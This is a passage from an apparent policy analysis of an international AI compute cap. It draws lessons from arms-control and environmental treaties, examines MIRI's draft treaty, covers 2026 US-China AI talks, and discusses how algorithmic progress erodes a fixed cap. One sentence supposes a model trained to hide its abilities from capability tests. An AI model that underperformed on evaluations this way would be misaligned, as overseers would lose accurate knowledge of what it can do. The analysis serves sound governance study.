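|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,420 | 1,537 | 1,444 | 1,549 |
| Deployed launchers | 700 | 882 | 652 | 659 | 521 | 527 | 540 |
| All launchers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 800 | 865 | 779 | 759 |

Both countries met all three limits by the deadline in February 2018. The United States had to make cuts to meet each of them, while Russia was already below two of them when the treaty began. But by September 2022 Russia was only one warhead below the warhead limit, so the limit was probably restraining it too. The warhead totals count each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

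Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328 before inspections stopped in 2020. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* records that the two countries agreed to stop because of the pandemic. Inspections never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia also suspended the data exchanges. It demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

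Russia said it would still respect the central limits, and the evidence suggests it mostly did. The Federation of American Scientists quotes US State Department reports that found no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", though Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" in 2024. American analysts reached that conclusion without inspectors, using satellites and other intelligence, which apparently allowed them to rule out a large breach but not a small one.

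Russia stayed at or near the limit for three years without inspections. Reciprocity may have been enough, because a large build-up would have been expensive and would have given the United States a reason to add warheads too. It therefore seems too strong to say, as members of the House Armed Services Committee did in 2023, that agreements like this "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" if nobody can enforce them.

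The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but without verification. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President Trump first called this a good idea, then told the New York Times in January that "if it expires, it expires". TWZ (2026) reported that on the day the treaty expired he called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one, and that his press secretary said she knew of no temporary arrangement. American officials want any new agreement to include other nuclear powers. RFE/RL reported that one official told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China refuses to join for now because its arsenal is much smaller.

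Neither country can expand its deployed arsenal overnight, so the other side would have time to respond. If both countries loaded as many warheads as possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this highly unlikely. The Federation estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines. By contrast, the 100,000-chip cluster from earlier sections could exceed a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

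### Greenhouse gases

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012, mostly relative to 1990. The European Union had to cut emissions by 8%, and Japan and Canada by 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. A country that emitted more than its target could still comply by buying credits from countries that had emitted less than theirs, or from projects that reduced emissions elsewhere.

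All 36 countries that took part to the end complied legally, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen. But nine of them emitted more than their targets and needed credits, so only 27 complied numerically.

Some countries had to do very little to meet their Kyoto Protocol targets. Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level because much of Soviet industry had collapsed, so it had a huge surplus of allowances. A 2015 study from the Stockholm Environment Institute found that about three-quarters of the credits from one of the Protocol's schemes, used mostly by Russia and Ukraine, probably didn't represent real additional cuts. A compute treaty that let countries trade allowances would have the same problem if some countries started with far more than they could use.

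Countries that would have found the Kyoto Protocol's targets most expensive could stay out or leave. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Canada's emissions were about 17% above their 1990 level in 2010, and in December 2011 its government announced it would withdraw. The environment minister said staying in would mean buying about C$14 billion of credits. The withdrawal took effect after a year's notice, on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended.

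Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country lost 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the second period for every tonne over its target in the first. This couldn't deter a country that refused to accept a second target, as Japan and Russia both did. Countries that stayed out of the Protocol also lost very little. Americans benefited from other countries' cuts as much as anyone, and American companies kept their access to members' markets.

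### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It froze industrialised countries' consumption at the 1986 level and set a schedule to halve it by the end of the 1990s, with slightly looser limits on production. Later amendments required these countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Governments have now ended about 98% of the production of ozone-damaging substances covered by the treaty.

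The treaty also banned trade in these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and later trade in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. South Korea, a major exporter of such products, is often cited as having joined for this reason. From 1990, a fund financed by richer countries paid developing countries' extra costs of complying. Every UN member state has since joined.

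The Montreal Protocol required real changes from industry, but they turned out to be affordable because chemical companies developed substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses the difference in costs between the two treaties. He cites an official estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. For Kyoto, he cites an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of climate damage are higher, but these figures help explain why American governments treated the two agreements so differently.

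So trade restrictions don't fully explain why states complied with the Montreal Protocol. They worked on countries that had little reason to resist, and the largest producer already wanted the limit. The limit was harder on Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline. The other members bargained, accepting a later deadline in return for restrictions on Russian exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close Russia's factories.

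There has been at least one serious breach since. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after this became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Outsiders could detect the breach because CFC-11 spreads through the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace.

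### How MIRI would enforce its cap

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would use all three substitutes for a court. Any country could join, but an executive council would govern the agreement. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical staff.

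Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. If that wasn't enough, members could stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. These restrictions resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and they should work well against most countries because few companies can make advanced chips. They would work less well against China, which has its own growing chip industry.

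If one member suspected another of a breach, the dispute would go through these steps.

1. The suspicious country notifies the other, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If this doesn't settle the matter, the council can order an inspection of a suspected site. The country must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a breach, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
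4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members can sabotage computer systems, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force.

The pressure in step 4 and the force in step 5 could also be used against countries outside the treaty. Force could come sooner in an emergency. A country that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the council would review the action. The draft forbids using force to take territory or change a government.

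These steps would be most useful against smaller countries. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, a finding against itself and any official call for sanctions. Either could still act without the council's approval, and each would have its own intelligence and inspectors at the other's approved training runs. But between the two, the treaty would depend on reciprocity and, in the end, the threat that one nuclear power would attack the other. Members would promise not to retaliate against justified attacks, but it is hard to imagine a superpower keeping that promise after its data centres had been bombed.

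The rules on withdrawal are equally hard to apply to a superpower. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. MIRI acknowledges that this goes beyond the usual terms of earlier treaties, and that sanctions didn't stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons. As a stronger safeguard, it suggests that each superpower could have a switch to permanently disable the other's chips.

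### Would the United States and China accept this?

The United States and China both have reasons to refuse. MIRI admits that its agreement would give up the American lead in AI because the same absolute cap would apply to everyone, whereas the Washington treaty let the United States keep a larger fleet than Japan. China tends to suspect that American proposals for limits are meant to hold it back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see such proposals "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

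The best argument that the two governments might accept a treaty is that each fears the other's breakthrough more than its own restraint. But that fear can just as easily lead to a race. It favours a treaty only if a government also thinks that it might lose the race, or that winning would be almost as dangerous as losing. MIRI relies mainly on the second belief because it expects that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably threaten everyone, including the country that built it. If both governments believed this, neither would want to cheat, and they would mostly need reassurance about each other. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat.

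MIRI wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist yet. It thinks this could change once leaders understand the danger, and proposes starting with smaller steps that build confidence. The hardest part of the plan, getting governments to agree, therefore depends on future events. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty that might be easier to accept. It would allow training above a compute threshold under strict supervision, and national AI safety institutes, working together, could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

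### The talks so far

The United States and China have been discussing AI risks since 2023, but their first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to American export controls. In November 2024, though, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

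The talks resumed in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Trump and Xi agreed in May to begin an official dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

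The first round of the new dialogue was due in November. Its agenda included sharing methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is unclear exactly what either side promised.

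Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

None of the agreements announced so far limits how much compute either country may use for training. The United States is instead trying to limit China's compute unilaterally. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should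 involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement that the military agreement wouldn't affect the two countries' competition over AI. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

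## Can a compute cap be kept and still fail in its purpose?

A cap of 10^24 FLOP stays fixed, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. If this continues, one developer could train the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent, even if every developer complied. Limits in public finance have failed this way too. Spain and Ireland had budget surpluses in 2007, a few years before they needed rescue loans.

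### How fast does a fixed number lose its meaning?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. This figure usually includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper using data from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. It covered only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a threefold fall calculated from the prices of open models and Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold.

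Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data for models of different sizes. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, better methods and data raised it by another 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

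$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

This estimate depends heavily on how much extra compute helps, which differs across the three families. Using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives a twentyfold fall, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of AI ability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year on an average using the author's own weights. The paper forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range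 of 2 to 50.

The table shows how many years it would take, at each rate, until 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column shows how long a single H100 at 40% utilization would need, five years from now, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 | One H100's time for today's 10^24 model, after five years |
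|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 years | 4 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 4 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 7 hours |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 40 minutes |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 3 seconds |

The last column suggests that the fastest rates can't continue for long. They may also depend on stronger models, whose answers later developers can use as training data. If everyone kept to a cap, developers could still use this method to catch up with today's best models, but progress would probably slow after that.

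Progress might also slow because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. According to Epoch AI's summary, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, a cap on the size of training runs also limits how much developers gain from new ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to 10^23. Epoch AI also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress.

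AI may be speeding up AI research. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Estimates based on earlier years may therefore be too low.

### Gains that a training cap doesn't count

Developers can also improve a model in ways that a cap on training compute counts too little or not at all. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at tasks such as coding and search. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason before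 answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let developers cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of later training stays at $2 million.

A cap on all training compute, including reinforcement learning, might have forbidden GPT-4.5 but still allowed GPT-5. Heim and Koessler's method counts only the main training run, so it would leave out reinforcement learning altogether. Part of GPT-5's saving in compute was a one-off, because developers could expand reinforcement learning with little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total. Epoch AI expected that period to end within about a year and OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Fithian's estimate of more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra seems to fit this prediction.

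A finished model can also give better answers if it computes for longer, and a training cap doesn't count that extra compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine training thresholds. A limit on processing speed would slow such a model down, but its owner could let it run for longer. Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that very large amounts of computing might be feasible only on big clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

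In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Suppose a developer under MIRI's treaty used the answers of an existing 10^26 FLOP model to train a new one with 10^24 FLOP. The older model's training presumably wouldn't count towards the cap, but the compute used to generate the answers might, depending on how the authorities settled the dispute over synthetic data described earlier.

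Distillation alone would mostly spread existing abilities to smaller models. A developer could do more with it by letting a model work on problems at length, training a successor to give the improved answers immediately, and repeating the process. GovAI's report describes this as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. If each successor counted as a new model, every training run could stay below the cap.

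| Source of improvement | Does a cap on training compute count it? | What MIRI's draft treaty would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Yes, if the cap covers every stage of training | Limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP |
| Computing for longer in use | No | Allow it for existing models |
| Training on a stronger model's answers | The new model's training counts, and perhaps the writing of the answers | Allow only older training methods in monitored runs |
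| Better algorithms | No | Ban research into them |

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that a model's abilities also depend on its tools, such as web search and software for running code. A developer can improve these without further training.

### Who should change the number?

A treaty could lower the cap by a fixed factor every year. Negotiators would set the factor once, and everyone would know the cap years in advance. But estimates of the right factor range from 3 to 60, and companies that wanted to keep training would argue for 3. If the cap fell threefold a year while the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold, the cap would be 32 times too high after five years. Developers could also rush to start large runs just before each reduction.

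A lower cap is also harder to police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters as algorithms improved. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip after two and a half years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or after 19 months if it grew sixfold each year. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

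An expert body could instead revise the number as evidence arrives, but the power to revise it may go unused. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. President Biden's executive order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. None of these thresholds has changed so far, although Biden's order lasted less than 15 months and California's first recommendations aren't due yet.

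In Europe, those who want to change the threshold mostly want to raise it, because so many models now exceed 10^25 FLOP. But models trained with just under that much compute can do far more than such models could in 2023, which is a reason to lower it. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. It has to rise as developers use more compute if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every dangerous model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators also monitor data, algorithmic innovation and the compute used to run models.

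Companies could mislead an expert body because they hold most of the evidence about their own methods. Governments could also overrule it, since MIRI's draft would let either the United States or China veto a lower cap. The experts would also make mistakes. Ho and colleagues tested their ability score on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace hadn't changed. If the body lowered the cap at every alarm, developers would find it hard to plan training runs that last for months.

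Restricting research would deal with the erosion more directly. MIRI argues that a schedule can't anticipate sudden advances, and cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Under its proposed treaty, the authorities would decide which research to forbid and monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

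Researchers could easily evade such a ban by presenting a general improvement as work on a permitted application, or by moving to a country outside the treaty. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let inspectors into secret programmes, and that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research itself. The ban could let the cap stay at the same number for longer, but scientists would often be unsure whether a project was legal. MIRI itself says that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary for a pause of more than a few months. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a late ban would leave earlier discoveries in use.

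A limit on measured capability would cover every improvement, whatever caused it. Amodei prefers this approach, and OpenAI's perplexity proposal is a version of it. Whoever designed the tests would have much of the power, and a developer could train a model to hide its abilities from the tests. A capability limit would also be the least predictable option for developers, who could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before learning that it was illegal, and the dangerous model would already exist by then.

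The best compromise is probably Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan to adjust a compute limit based on capability tests. Developers would know before training whether a run was allowed, but the tests would have to detect new dangers early enough for someone to lower the limit.

### When should a cap end?

A cap can also fail by lasting too long. If researchers learned to make much more capable models safe, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would needlessly keep people from better medicines and other benefits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them set conditions for ending the treaty once it had served its purpose. They mostly contained rules for how a dissatisfied member could leave.

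Several countries have used these exits. In 2002, the United States used a clause about "extraordinary events" to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under a similar clause, but many other members don't recognise its withdrawal. No country has left the Montreal Protocol.

Finke also considered when governments should raise or end a cap on training compute. The table gives his ratings of the main options.

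| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Accuracy in tracking the danger | Ease of verification | Freedom left to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| A lack of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
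| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The last option comes closest to the purpose of the cap, but somebody has to define "enough". Finke discusses asking a council of experts, or requiring a capable model that paid testers can't provoke into harmful answers. Governments might disagree with the experts, and a model could pass such a test and still be dangerous in other ways. A lack of incidents is easier to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one deliberately.

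Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

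He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to reach the cap and started building, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. This reasoning works for a cap near the size of today's largest training runs, but not for MIRI's cap, which a country with 1,000 chips could break in 29 days. A member that gave notice on the first day would have to wait about three more months before it could lawfully respond.

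A fixed cap would also become less restrictive over the agreement's five years. Even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run at the end of the agreement would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Finke accepts that a compute cap alone wouldn't stop AI from improving, so his plan would also need one of the remedies above.

His plan also favors governments that want the cap to end, because they could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. To reduce this risk, he suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members could be enough. MIRI's draft instead favors governments that want to keep the cap. It has no end date, and its conditions for lifting the cap include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. Either superpower could also use its veto to keep the cap in place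 after the danger had passed.
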